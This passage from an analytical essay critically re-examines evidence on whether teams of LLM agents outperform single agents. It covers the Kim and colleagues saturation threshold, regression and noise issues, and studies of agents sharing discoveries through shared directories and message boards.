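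Among the OpenAI models, the benefit falls from about 26 points to 4 to −5 as capability rises. It also falls as a share of failures removed (from 28% to 6% to −14%) and as a percentage of the baseline, so the choice of measure does not change the direction this time. The benefit declines among the Google models too. For the two Claude models it rises, from −25 points to about −9, although both still performed better as single agents.

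The Intelligence Index predicts these results poorly. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 both have an index of 47, but one solved 15% of the tasks alone and gained 15 points from working in a team, while the other solved 70% alone and lost 25 points. The effect of a team depends on how good the model is at the particular job. Kim and colleagues had the same problem with the index, so they built an alternative from each model's average single-agent score on the six benchmarks. It correlated only moderately with the Intelligence Index (r = 0.45) and predicted their results somewhat better.

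On Terminal-Bench, the same three OpenAI models showed the opposite pattern. The benefit was −1 point for GPT-5 nano, −2.5 for GPT-5 mini and +16 for GPT-5. All three scored only 25 or 30% alone, so even GPT-5, the strongest, had plenty of room to improve, and only its teams did better than a single agent.

The 45% threshold applies to a model's score on a given set of tasks, and I think this is the most important limit on using saturation to explain how the benefit of coordination changes with capability. As models improve, they pass 45% on any fixed benchmark. By 2026 even GPT-5.4 nano, a small and cheap model, solved 69.8% of SWE-bench Verified working alone, according to the testing firm Vals AI. But people also give better models harder work, where the baseline is low again. So even if teams stop being useful for today's tasks, as saturation predicts, they may still be useful for the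 tasks people give next year's models.

### How well did the threshold predict the added benchmarks?

Kim and colleagues report that the 45% rule was right in 94% of the 16 cases on the two added benchmarks (eight models on each). The published scores give that result, 15 out of 16, only if one compares the single agent with the *best* of its four teams and counts Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored exactly 45% on Terminal-Bench, as above the threshold. With the average of the four teams instead, the rule is right in 13 cases, or 81%.

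Comparing the single agent with the best of four teams favors the teams, because the scores are noisy. In three of the nine cases below the threshold, the best team beat the single agent by one task out of twenty, which could easily be luck.

In six of the seven cases above the threshold, none of the four teams beat the single agent. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified. If all five ways of organizing the work were equally good, the single agent would come first or tie for first in only about a quarter to a third of cases. So the evidence that teams of this kind hinder an agent that is already doing well is stronger than the evidence that they help a weak one.

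The position of the threshold is less certain. A straight line fitted to the eight models on SWE-bench Verified reaches zero benefit at a baseline of 44%, almost exactly where Kim and colleagues put the threshold. On Terminal-Bench, the fitted line reaches zero at about 26%.

### Twenty tasks and a weak baseline

Each of the 20 tasks is worth 5 points, so GPT-5's 5-point drop means that it solved 13 tasks alone and its teams solved 12 on average. Kim and colleagues give each score an uncertainty range, typically about 20 points either way, and acknowledge that individual comparisons are underpowered.

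Agents' scores also vary from one run to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six combinations of model and agent software ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, at two settings of the randomness in the model's output. Scores for the same setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs, with a typical standard deviation of about 1.5 points. This noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so on 20 tasks the standard deviation would be about five times as large, or 7.5 points. They calculate that reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the full benchmark (summarized in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, 2026).

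The 26-point benefit for GPT-5 nano is too big for that to explain. A single GPT-5 nano agent solved one task, while the centralized and decentralized teams solved seven each. But the single agent did suspiciously badly, which is a different reason to doubt the benefit. The benchmark's own team (SWE-bench, 2025) ran the same three OpenAI models as single agents with a very simple program and a limit of 250 steps. GPT-5 mini scored about 5 points below GPT-5, and GPT-5 nano scored roughly half as much as GPT-5. In the Google and MIT experiment, mini scored 25 points below GPT-5, and nano scored a thirteenth as much as GPT-5.

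The limit of 10 rounds for a single agent may be the reason. In the SWE-bench runs, the returns from extra steps became small only after about 30. A tight limit would most hurt a weaker model that needs more attempts to find a fault, so a team with 27 or 45 rounds would seem to help it a lot. Vals AI measured 69.0% for GPT-5 with the same simple program, so half of that would put GPT-5 nano at about 35%, slightly above the 31% that its teams averaged. The comparison is loose because the task samples differ. Still, much of the largest benefit in the table could come from letting the model work for longer.

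The cap on gains in points explains less, because it can push the benefit towards zero but not below it. The benefit was negative for all five models that scored 50% or more alone.

### Can noise alone produce saturation?

A subtler statistical problem is that the single agent's score is on both axes of the graph, because the benefit is the team's score minus the single agent's. If a single agent has an unlucky run, its baseline is too low and the benefit is too high by the same amount. A lucky run does the reverse. Even if teamwork did nothing, models with low measured baselines would tend to show a gain and models with high ones a loss. If GPT-5 nano had solved three more tasks alone, for example, its baseline would have been 20% and the benefit 11 points instead of 26.

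Medical researchers know this problem well. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) describes trials of blood-pressure drugs that seemed to work best in the patients with the highest initial readings, a pattern that disappeared under a more appropriate analysis. In the paper's extreme case, the first and second measurements are unrelated but equally variable. The correlation between the first measurement and the change is then −1/√2, or about −0.71, which would look like a strong finding in most studies.

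One remedy they recommend, Blomqvist's method, is simple enough to apply here. Let b be the slope of a straight line fitted to benefit against baseline, and k the share of the variance in the measured baselines that is noise. The corrected slope is

(b + k) / (1 − k).

On SWE-bench Verified, b is −0.58, meaning that each extra point of baseline goes with 0.58 points less benefit. The single-agent scores range from 5% to 75%, with a standard deviation of 27 points. Because the spread is so wide, correcting for noise with a standard deviation of 7.5 points would change the slope only slightly, to −0.55 (k = 0.08).

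It matters more on Terminal-Bench. The raw slope is similar, at −0.53, but the models are closer together, so k is 0.26 and the corrected slope is −0.35. The corrected slope depends heavily on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only two models with baselines of 45% or more.

The correction accounts only for random noise, so it doesn't fix a baseline that is too low for a systematic reason, such as a tight limit on rounds. A better test would run each single agent several times with as many rounds as it can use, then sort the models by one set of runs and calculate the benefit from another. Chiolero and colleagues discuss a version of this and warn that it has the opposite bias, making a real relationship look weaker than it is.

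## How "accelerating" became "linear" in the same study

Kim and colleagues also tested for acceleration directly. The first version of their paper reported accelerating returns to capability. They withdrew that finding within days, in the second version, and their conclusion in the 2026 version is the same as in the second.

| Version | Index range of the models | Squared term | p-value | Conclusion |
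|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, December 2025 | 34 to 66 | 0.256 | 0.010 | Returns accelerate |
| Second, days later | 42 to 71 | 0.007 | 0.509 | No super-linear gains |
| April 2026 | 42 to 71 | −0.000 | 0.977 | Returns are linear |

The 2026 version still has traces of the change. In the list of contributions, Kim and colleagues describe a "non-linear relationship" between capability and performance, then report "consistent linear returns" in the next sentence. Google's January 2026 summary, written after the reversal, still used the word "accelerate". In the abstract of the journal version, Kim and colleagues mention neither linear nor accelerating growth, and instead call the single-agent baseline the most robust predictor of whether a team helps.

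### What a squared term tests

A regression fits an equation to a set of results. The simplest equation that can bend is

score = a + bI + cI²,

where I is the model's capability index. If c is zero, the graph is a straight line with slope b, and if c is positive, it bends upward. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate of c at least this far from zero if the true value were zero. At p = 0.010 that would be a rare accident. At p = 0.977 the estimate is about as close to zero as it could be.

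A high p-value doesn't prove that the line is straight, though. The 95% confidence interval for the squared term in the 2026 version runs from −0.019 to 0.018, but it is wider than it looks because the coefficients are per standard deviation of each predictor. At the upper end, one more index point would add about 0.6 percentage points to the score of a model with an index of 42 and about 2 points at 71. The data are therefore compatible with a slope that roughly triples over the tested range or, at the lower end of the interval, one that falls to about a third.

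### Centring can't explain the reversal

Kim and colleagues attribute the clearer result on capability to centring, which means subtracting the average index, 57.5, from every model's index before squaring it. Without centring, the index and its square are almost perfectly correlated, because the square rises steadily with the index between 42 and 71. Centring reduced the variance inflation factor, a standard measure of this overlap, from 200 to 1.1, and the linear effect of capability became significant.

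Centring does change the linear coefficient. Suppose three models with index values of 40, 50 and 60 score 20, 25 and 40%. The curve through these points is

score = 100 − 4I + 0.05I².

If J is the index minus 50, the same curve is

score = 25 + J + 0.05J².

The linear coefficient changed from −4 to +1 because it was the slope at an index of zero, where there are no models, and is now the slope at 50. The squared coefficient is 0.05 in both equations, and they make the same prediction for every model. With noisier data, their errors would therefore be the same, and so would the p-value for the squared term. This remains true in the full regression, which also multiplies the index by three other variables, because each of those variables is included on its own too.

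If the first version squared the uncentred index and measured the result in standard deviations, centring the index would make the squared coefficient look much smaller. With the 2026 index values, the standard deviation of the uncentred square is about 14 times that of the centred one, so 0.256 would become roughly 0.018. But the uncertainty would shrink by the same factor, leaving the p-value at 0.010, so something else must have raised it to 0.509.

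### The index itself changed

Between the first two versions, the lowest index value rose by 8 points and the highest by 5, so Kim and colleagues did more than shift every value by the same amount. Even so, compressing the whole scale uniformly, from a width of 32 points to 29, would not change the p-value of the squared term. The p-value changes only if the new index moves some models by more than uniform rescaling would.

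This can easily happen when the mix of tests changes. In the 2026 paper, every model's index equals the plain average of the eight test scores listed beside it. Kim and colleagues say the official Intelligence Index also covers two tests of agents, Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom, but neither is in that average. The choice of tests matters a lot for some models. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 both have an index of 47, but on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Gemini scored 73% and Claude 21%. Without that test, Gemini would drop to 43 and Claude would rise to 51, a gap of more than a quarter of the tested range.

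An uneven revision of the index could therefore have removed the acceleration. The published ranges can't establish that it did, because their end points are also consistent with uniform compression, and the scores or the other terms in the regression may have changed too. Rerunning the first regression with only the index values replaced would show whether the index was the cause. If it was, the original acceleration depended on one particular way of spacing nine models, which makes it weak evidence about the effect of capability.

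### The regression predicts scores, not benefits

A bigger problem in all three versions is that the regression predicts the success rate of each setup, whether a single agent or a team, rather than the benefit of using a team. In the 2026 version, 52 of the 260 results come from single agents and 208 from teams. The squared term applies to all of them, so it tests whether *scores* accelerate with capability. Scores can rise without any change in what teamwork adds, as in the earlier example of three models with a constant 10-point benefit.

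The equation has a constant (0.430) and 19 other terms. The last column of the table shows what happens to each one when we subtract the prediction for a single agent from the prediction for a team using the same model on the same benchmark.

| Term | Coefficient | p-value | In the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index, I | 0.126 | 0.008 | Cancels |
| I² | −0.000 | 0.977 | Cancels |
| Number of tools, log(1 + T) | 0.166 | <0.001 | Cancels |
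| Single-agent baseline, P | 0.250 | 0.001 | Cancels |
| I × log(1 + T) | −0.051 | 0.112 | Cancels |
| Number of agents, log(1 + n) | 0.040 | 0.487 | Remains |
| Extra turns compared with one agent, log(1 + O) | 0.011 | 0.611 | Remains |
| Messages per turn, c | −0.013 | 0.585 | Remains |
| Similarity of the agents' outputs, R | 0.006 | 0.780 | Remains |
| Efficiency, E (success divided by relative number of turns) | −0.011 | 0.733 | Remains |
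| Error amplification, log(1 + A) | 0.014 | 0.658 | Remains |
| P × log(1 + n) | −0.236 | 0.004 | Remains |
| E × T | −0.096 | 0.002 | Remains |
| O × T | −0.033 | 0.211 | Remains |
| A × T | 0.022 | 0.332 | Remains |
| R × n | 0.024 | 0.034 | Remains |
| A × P | −0.080 | 0.022 | Remains |
| I × E | −0.011 | 0.653 | Remains |
| c × I | −0.016 | 0.457 | Remains |

For the terms that contain capability, the subtraction looks like this:

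team = 0.126 I − 0.000 I² − 0.051 I log(1 + T) − 0.011 I E(team) − 0.016 I c(team) + other terms

single agent = 0.126 I − 0.000 I² − 0.051 I log(1 + T) − 0.011 I E(single) − 0.016 I c(single) + other terms

difference = −0.011 I [E(team) − E(single)] − 0.016 I [c(team) − c(single)] + other terms

The first three capability terms are the same for the team and the single agent, so they cancel out when the two are compared. These include the linear term behind the claim of linear growth and the squared term behind both the claim of acceleration and its later withdrawal. The significant coefficient of 0.126 shows that better models score higher, alone or in teams.

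Only the two remaining capability terms could show a changing benefit, and neither is distinguishable from zero (p = 0.653 and 0.457). They also largely cancel each other. With the published values for efficiency and messages, the predicted benefit of a centralized team falls by about 2 points from the bottom to the top of the tested capability range. For an independent team, it rises by 3 to 6 points, depending on how one scales the products. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty.

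Both terms in the difference are also linear in I, so the equation could not represent a coordination benefit that grows super-linearly with capability, even if the data contained one. It would need a product such as I² × log(1 + n), which would let the curve for teams bend differently from the curve for single agents. Neither the first version's 0.256 nor the later 0.977 is therefore good evidence about whether the benefit of coordination accelerates.

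### Could the baseline bring capability back in?

Capability could still affect the difference indirectly, through the single-agent baseline. Stronger models usually have higher baselines, and the product of baseline and number of agents has a large negative coefficient (−0.236). The product of baseline and error amplification also has a negative coefficient. If the baseline rises with capability, the equation predicts that teams will help stronger models *less*, which is the saturation effect again. The benefit could then follow a curve as capability increases, but only because the baseline did, and no coefficient tests for that curve.

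The baseline may not vary by model. Kim and colleagues say it captures variation within benchmarks. But when they used the equation to predict results for three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the predictions for all three were identical, even though the models' solo scores ranged from 34 to 45%. They seem to have used a single baseline for the whole benchmark. If they also did this when fitting the equation, the baseline terms describe differences between kinds of work, not between models.

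The coordination measures have a similar limitation. According to Kim and colleagues, each is a constant for a given way of organizing a team. Every centralized team gets an efficiency of 0.120 and 0.39 messages per turn, whether it runs on GPT-5 nano or GPT-5. The measures therefore can't show whether stronger models delegate better or waste fewer messages, even though more reliable hand-offs were the best theoretical reason to expect acceleration.

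Using constants also causes a mathematical problem. Seven terms in the table depend only on how the agents are organized: the six single measures from the number of agents to error amplification, plus R × n. Five ways of organizing agents can determine at most four such coefficients besides the intercept, so infinitely many combinations of the seven would fit equally well. The seven include the 0.040 for the number of agents, which Kim and colleagues use to calculate the 45% threshold. They report that their predictors don't overlap badly, which could not be true if the constants went in as described, so perhaps some of the measures did vary. The capability terms don't have this problem.

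### How the coefficients hold up

Kim and colleagues checked the regression in several ways. One check adjusts for related results by treating the six benchmarks as clusters. This adjustment weakened the saturation term (baseline × agents) and made some uncertainty estimates up to 2.9 times as large. It also raised the p-value of the linear capability term from 0.008 to 0.059, so even the effect of capability on scores is no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

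The baseline on its own stayed significant, as did A × P (p = 0.030). Kim and colleagues report the result for A × P inconsistently. In one paragraph of the 2026 version, they say that both terms are still significant after the correction, and in the next that only the baseline is. In the journal abstract, they treat A × P as still significant. A × P is relevant to the benefit of teams because it remains after the subtraction. It suggests that error-prone kinds of team are at a greater disadvantage where the baseline is high, but it contains no direct measure of capability.

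Another check corrects for the number of tests. With 19 coefficients, about one would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if none of them mattered. The Holm–Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest p-value by 19, the next by 18, and so on. Three terms remained significant after this correction: the number of tools, the baseline, and E × T. Kim and colleagues call the linear capability term "suggestive", with a corrected p-value below 0.10. But its uncorrected p-value of 0.008 is the fifth smallest in the table, so the method multiplies it by 15, which gives about 0.12.

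They applied this correction only to the original p-values, not to the clustered ones. With both corrections, even the baseline would have a p-value of about 0.076 (0.004 times 19).

The coordination terms as a group do little to improve the predictions. Kim and colleagues tested the equations on results held back from the fitting. A short equation with only the index, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in scores. The full equation, with 16 more parameters, explained 37.3%, and its accuracy varied a lot between the five held-back portions (a standard deviation of 17 percentage points). They also compared the equations by AIC, a measure of fit that is adjusted for the number of terms, where lower is better. The full equation's AIC is −236.3, compared with −238.8 for the short one, and is the worst of the four they list, although they present it as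 the best.

The study's alternative capability index, built from single-agent scores, raised the explained variation to 41.3% and reversed none of the findings. Some of that increase comes from using the same scores twice, since they are also among the outcomes the index is used to predict.

### Nine models are too few to detect a curve

The regression has 260 results but only nine models, two of which have the same index. Testing GPT-5 on another benchmark gives a better estimate of how GPT-5 does, but it doesn't add another level of capability. The sample size for judging whether the curve bends is therefore closer to nine than to 260. Clustering by benchmark doesn't address this, and clustering by model would be the more natural check on the capability terms, since a quirk of one model can affect all 20 or 30 of its results.

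Capability is also confounded with the company that made the model. The three Claude models have index values from 42 to 55, and the three OpenAI models from 59 to 71. If OpenAI's models work better in teams for a reason unrelated to capability, the curve will seem to turn upward at the top. Fitting each company's models separately doesn't help, because a curve with a squared term passes exactly through any three points, leaving no data to test it.

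We can roughly calculate how strong the acceleration would have to be for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Suppose we average each model's benefit over all the benchmarks, and individual models stray from the true curve by about 5 points. If the curve starts out flat at zero at an index of 42, the benefit would have to reach about 60 points at an index of 71. If the models strayed by only 2 points, it would still have to reach about 25 points.

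The published results for SWE-bench Verified allow a direct test on one benchmark, with the benefit of teamwork as the outcome. For the eight models in the earlier table, the squared coefficient is −0.03 percentage points per squared index point, with a 95% interval from about −0.33 to 0.26. At the upper end of that interval, a model 12 index points from the middle of the range would gain almost 40 percentage points more from teamwork than a straight line through the middle predicts. At the lower end, it would gain almost 50 percentage points less.

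## Agents that share discoveries while they work

The teams in the Google and MIT experiment mostly split a task up or argued about the answer. Each agent can instead work on the whole problem and tell the others what it finds. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested this on problems that are hard to divide in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, and their teams did far better than the same number of agents working separately.

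### One directory and no roles

The agents on each team have the same model, tools and instructions, and no leader. They work in separate sessions, but all of them can read and write in a shared directory that holds a log of findings, a record of failed ideas and a list of scores. At the start, each agent claims a numbered slot and writes down an approach that differs from those already there. The prompt tells agents to adopt a teammate's approach only if it has clearly scored better, and even then to keep something different about their own version. Without these rules, the whole team might settle on the same idea.

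Park and colleagues compare best@k, the best result from k agents that work separately, with team@k, the result from k agents that share the directory. Each agent has the same allowance in both cases. Separate agents already benefit from having several tries, as in the earlier formula for four tries and a perfect checker. If team@k is higher than best@k, sharing has provided a benefit beyond that of the extra tries.

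### Puzzle games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small grid games in which the player must work out the rules, controls and goal by trying things. Each game has six to ten levels. Park and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 games, with 64 solo trials per game and 20 trials for each team size. The percentages are the average chance of finishing a game.

| Number of agents (k) | Separate agents (best@k) | Team (team@k) | Separate agents needed to match the team |
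|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

In their abstract, Park and colleagues summarize this as k communicating agents matching 4k independent ones. The multiple was 4.3 for teams of three and 6.6 for teams of five, so the advantage grew with team size. But they tested only these two sizes and note that returns may diminish beyond five agents.

The figure of 33 could also have changed a lot with the result of a single trial. The published rates imply that solo agents finished only three of the 25 games, one of them six times in 64 trials and the other two once each. If one of those two single successes had been a failure, matching the team of five would have taken all 64 solo agents. With one more success, about 26 would have been enough.

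Two games account for about 87% of the gap between best@5 and team@5, but the effect on them was large. On one, the success rate rose from 40% to 100%. On the other, none of the 64 solo agents finished, while teams of five finished in 65% of trials. Luck can't plausibly explain the second result, because zero successes in 64 trials is compatible with a true solo rate of up to about 5%, which would give five separate agents at most a 21% chance that at least one finishes.

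Teams of five used nearly twice as many output tokens as five separate agents. But Park and colleagues calculate that separate agents would need 4.9 times as many tokens as the team to match its final success rate. They also picked two games where teams had done well and allowed a single agent as many moves as the whole team. In one of these games, the single agent never finished, five separate agents finished in about 8% of trials, and the team finished in 15%.

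Some of the teams' benefit may also come from forced pacing. Agents that got ahead had to stop making moves until their teammates caught up, though they could still exchange notes. Separate agents had no such pauses.

### A relay instead of a race

Suppose a problem has two stages. Agent A needs one hour for the first stage and five for the second, while agent B needs five hours for the first and one for the second. Working separately, each takes six hours. If they share each solution as soon as one of them finds it, they finish in two hours.

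Park and colleagues use this idea to explain their results. If X(i, j) is the time agent i needs for stage j, then

separate agents: T = minimum over i of [X(i, 1) + X(i, 2) + … + X(i, m)]

team: T = [minimum over i of X(i, 1)] + … + [minimum over i of X(i, m)].

Agents working separately succeed quickly only if one of them is quick at every stage, whereas a team that shares discoveries can have a different quick agent at each stage. If each agent makes discoveries at random at a constant rate λ, a team of k agents takes m/(kλ) on average to finish m stages, so doubling the team halves the time. Suppose the deadline is proportional to the number of stages and falls between the team's average time and a single agent's. As the number of stages grows, the team's chance of meeting the deadline approaches 100%, and the chance that any agent working alone meets it approaches zero.

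Park and colleagues vary the number of agents in this model, but we can use a similar one to see what happens as the agents get better. Suppose a game has eight levels and each agent has a chance r of getting past any level within its budget. The probability that at least one of five agents finishes the game is 1 − (1 − r^8)^5 if they work separately and (1 − (1 − r)^5)^8 if they share every solution.

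| Chance of one agent passing a level (r) | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate agents | 0% | 0% | 2% | 26% | 60% | 94% |
| Team of five | 4% | 23% | 78% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Gain from sharing, in points | 4 | 23 | 76 | 72 | 40 | 6 |

The benefit grows faster and faster at first, peaks, and then almost disappears, so, as with the vote of three, the shape it appears to have depends on which models are tested. The numbers overstate the benefit because they are calculated as if agents fail independently and every discovery transfers perfectly. But the left side resembles the results on ARC-AGI-3, where even teams of five never finished 21 of the 25 games.

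### Packing shapes and shrinking a classifier

In the packing task, agents write a program that fits thousands of small shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. The score is the share of the rectangle that the shapes fill. Park and colleagues gave 60 solo Sonnet 4.6 agents three hours each, and the best scored 0.883. Twenty teams of three, using the same number of agent-hours, reached 0.945. The best published score was 0.894.

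The records of the winning run show three agents improving one idea in turn. The first proposed putting each piece where it touches the most occupied squares, but its program was slow and barely improved the score. Working only from the first agent's message, a second wrote a version fast enough to try every orientation of every piece. A third counted the walls of the box as occupied squares, which helped pieces fit snugly into the corners.

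The other task was to make the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. In 96 hours, a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents got the program down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best of four agents working separately and 2,461 for the best human solution. There was only one team run, so it's unclear how typical this result is.

### When separate agents did better

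Sharing discoveries takes time to help. On ARC-AGI-3, separate agents were ahead until each had used about 400,000 output tokens, and on digit recognition they led for roughly the first hour. Park and colleagues also gave a team of five agents the number of moves normally allowed to one. The team did worse than a single agent on both games tested. So even when total budgets are equal, whether coordination helps or hurts can depend on the size of the budget.

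Sharing also failed to beat separate attempts on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. One Sonnet 4.6 agent solved 52.5% of the tasks, two agents sharing their work solved 60.7%, and at least one of two separate agents succeeded on 62.4% (best@2). The difference between the two pairs is only about one and a half tasks. Best@2 also favors separate agents, because a user without the official tests might not know which attempt to keep.

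Park and colleagues think feedback explains the difference. An agent can check its packing score or the size of its digit program at any time, and it can easily tell when it has finished a game level. Terminal-Bench's official tests run only after the agents have stopped, and the checks available earlier are often incomplete. If agents can't tell which partial result is an improvement, they have nothing reliable to pass on. In the relay model, the task then has a single stage, and the two formulas become identical.

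### Do stronger models gain more from sharing?

The growth from 4.3 to 6.6 is growth with team size. The model was the same throughout, so it provides no evidence that better models gain more. Park and colleagues compare a weaker and a stronger model only once, in a 72-hour version of the packing task:

| Model | Best of 12 solo agents | Best of two teams of four | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.891 | 0.910 | 0.019 |
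| Claude Opus 4.6 (stronger) | 0.893 | 0.922 | 0.029 |

The stronger model gained more, but a Sonnet team had already scored 0.945 in three hours, so random variation between runs matters more than the difference between the models. The two models also performed almost equally well on this task when working alone.

The benefit doesn't keep growing indefinitely with team size either. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of up to 100 agents that shared a forum, using the fairly small model Qwen3.8-27B. Going from 64 to 100 agents lowered the score on all four tasks tested at both sizes. The best result from ten teams of ten beat the result from one team of 100 by 8 to 30%.

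Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison between teams of ten and separate agents on eight tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams clearly did better on tasks that were still hard for this model, but added little on easy tasks, where separate agents soon reached the top score. This is what we would expect from the right-hand side of the relay table.

*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of models. It tested 13 models on the same task, with and without a message board. Five copies of each model had to predict the outputs of the same eight hidden mathematical functions, and each copy could measure each function at only eight points. The prompt mentioned the board but did not tell the agents to use it or that they were all working on the same functions.

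Only three models improved substantially. Google's Argon 4 rose from 0.629 to 0.943, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing the average scores 0.5. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gained 0.113 and GPT-6 Astra 0.104. The other ten gained little or nothing. The OpenAI models that did better alone also sent more messages, averaging zero for GPT-6 Luna, 7 for GPT-5.6 Terra, 28 for Sol and 35 for Astra.

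This is the closest result here to a jump in the coordination benefit, but ability at the task explains only part of it. Working alone, Argon 4 scored only slightly higher than Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, yet it posted about 29 messages per run while they posted about five. The experiment measured both whether models chose to share and whether sharing helped, so telling them to post every measurement might move the jump or remove it. The experiment also isn't compute-matched in the usual sense. Agents that pool their results can have up to 40 measurements of each function instead of eight, and more data would help a single agent too.

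More communication between agents does not always improve their results. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) studies teams of a lead agent and workers, built on three tiers of OpenAI model: Sol, Terra and Luna, the weakest. In one setting, agents in Sol teams wrote each other 3.4 times as much text as agents in Luna teams. But giving the agents a messaging tool made no measurable difference to the results of Sol and Terra teams, and it lowered those of Luna teams by 4.4 to 7.1 points. Most messages were status reports to a lead that would receive each worker's results anyway, so they contained little new information.

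### Teams that learn how to work together

In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) studied teams that improve their own way of working. Their mathematics team consisted of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. After the team practiced on 15 competition problems, o3-mini studied the records and proposed new procedures, such as having each agent check one specific step of another's reasoning. Pappu and colleagues kept the ten most useful procedures and made no further changes to them. For each new problem, the team ran all ten, and o3-mini picked the solution with the best written support.

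On one problem from HMMT, a student mathematics competition, all three members first gave wrong answers. o3-mini had found the right method but counted five prime factors of a certain kind instead of six. DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, Claude checked it, and the team got the right answer.

The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics and physics benchmarks.

| Setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
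| Strongest member, answering once | 48.8% |
| Three copies of o3-mini, using the same procedures | 56.0% |
| o3-mini alone, playing every role in turn | 58.7% |
| Perfect choice among the three members' separate answers | 59.0% |
| Team of three different models | 66.7% |

The single o3-mini agent that played every role used roughly the same total compute as the team. About 10 points of the team's 17.9-point gain over its strongest member could therefore come from extra computation and better procedures. The remaining 8 points seem to come from mixing models, because three copies of o3-mini scored 2.7 points lower than one o3-mini agent with matched compute. The coordination benefit for o3-mini alone is therefore negative. A second team, for science and logic questions, shows a similar pattern. It scored 72.8%, compared with 72.1% for one model with matched compute and 70.9% for three copies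 of that model.

Pappu and colleagues emphasize that the mathematics team scored higher than it would have by always picking the best of its members' separate answers. They take this as proof that interaction produced new solutions. The HMMT problem is a convincing example, but the averages are weaker evidence because each member made only one separate attempt and the team had much more computation. On three of the five benchmarks, o3-mini playing every role by itself also beat the best of the separate answers.

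They did not vary capability. They used older models because stronger ones score so highly on several of these benchmarks that any gain from teamwork would be hard to see.

### Recognizing a correct answer

A team can produce the right answer and then fail to choose it. For 87.9% of the science and logic questions, at least one of the team's ten solutions was correct, but the final answer was right only 72.8% of the time.

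Pappu and colleagues measured how easy it is to recognize correct reasoning by showing ten other models one correct and one incorrect team solution to the same problem and asking which was better supported. Random guessing would score 50%. The table compares the results with the team's gain over its strongest member. The share of failures removed is calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark | Strongest member alone | Gain, in points | Share of failures removed | Judges chose the correct solution |
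|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 42.2% | 29.0 | 50% | 68.7% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 40.0% | 20.8 | 35% | 55.9% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 64.4% | 20.3 | 57% | 55.0% |
| HMMT 2026 (mathematics) | 26.3% | 13.1 | 18% | 51.9% |
| BBEH (logic) | 45.3% | 10.7 | 20% | 53.7% |
| GPQA (science) | 72.7% | 7.3 | 27% | 53.4% |
| TheoremQA (physics) | 71.1% | 6.1 | 21% | 42.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 79.7% | 2.7 | 13% | 51.7% |

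The rank correlation between the gain in points and the judges' success rate is 0.90, and it stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one benchmark is left out. But six of the eight success rates lie between 51 and 56%, so the ranking depends on small differences. The judges were also small or old models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and better judges might produce a different ranking.

The same table can be used to look for capability saturation. The rank correlation between the strongest member's score and the gain in points is −0.76, so teams gained less where a single agent was already good. This is partly because a strong agent leaves fewer points to gain. If we instead measure the share of failures the team removed, the correlation with the strongest member's score almost vanishes, at −0.19, while the correlation with the judges' success rate is still 0.74. HMMT left the most room for improvement,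 but the judges could barely tell right solutions from wrong ones, and the team removed only 18% of the failures. Eight benchmarks and two different teams are weak evidence, but they suggest that a team needs a way to recognize improvements as well as room to make them.

### A strong model on hard mathematics

Lattimer and colleagues raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score on hard mathematics problems from 35% to 57% by using a team of four agents. They also used ideas from management science to design a more elaborate organization, which reached 78%. Ordinary teams tended to settle on one line of reasoning early and stay there. The new system addresses this herding by exploring alternatives, and it addresses recognition by having a team check each promising answer.

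These percentages correspond to about 8, 13 and 18 of the 23 problems. A gain of five problems could be luck, but a gain of ten is less likely to be. The three scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from better organization and how much from more computation, since exploring alternatives and checking each promising answer both use tokens. All three scores are for GPT-6.1 Sol, so they show that a strong model can gain a lot from organization, but not whether a weaker one would gain less.

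### Why strong models can still benefit

GPT-6.1 Sol's 43-point gain and Sonnet 4.6's result on ARC-AGI-3 are both compatible with the finding that teams stop helping once models are capable enough, because the tasks were still hard for the models. The Google and MIT threshold is a single-agent score of 45% on the task. A single GPT-6.1 Sol agent scored 35%, and a single Sonnet 4.6 agent finished fewer than 1% of games.

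The benefit on a particular task can also disappear quickly. Park and colleagues mention that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on ARC-AGI-3. A team of Astra agents might finish the games in fewer moves, but it could hardly finish many more games. Harder problems could bring the benefit back, but only if they came with reliable feedback.

Better feedback could make the benefit grow with capability for a while. Proof checkers and numerical scores work equally well for weak and strong models, but on other tasks the agents have to judge each other's work themselves. If stronger models are better at that, the team will keep and use more of their discoveries, even as fewer failures remain to fix. Pappu and colleagues used the same panel of judges for every benchmark, so they could not test this. An experiment could test it by keeping the agents that propose solutions fixed and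 varying only the model that chooses between them.

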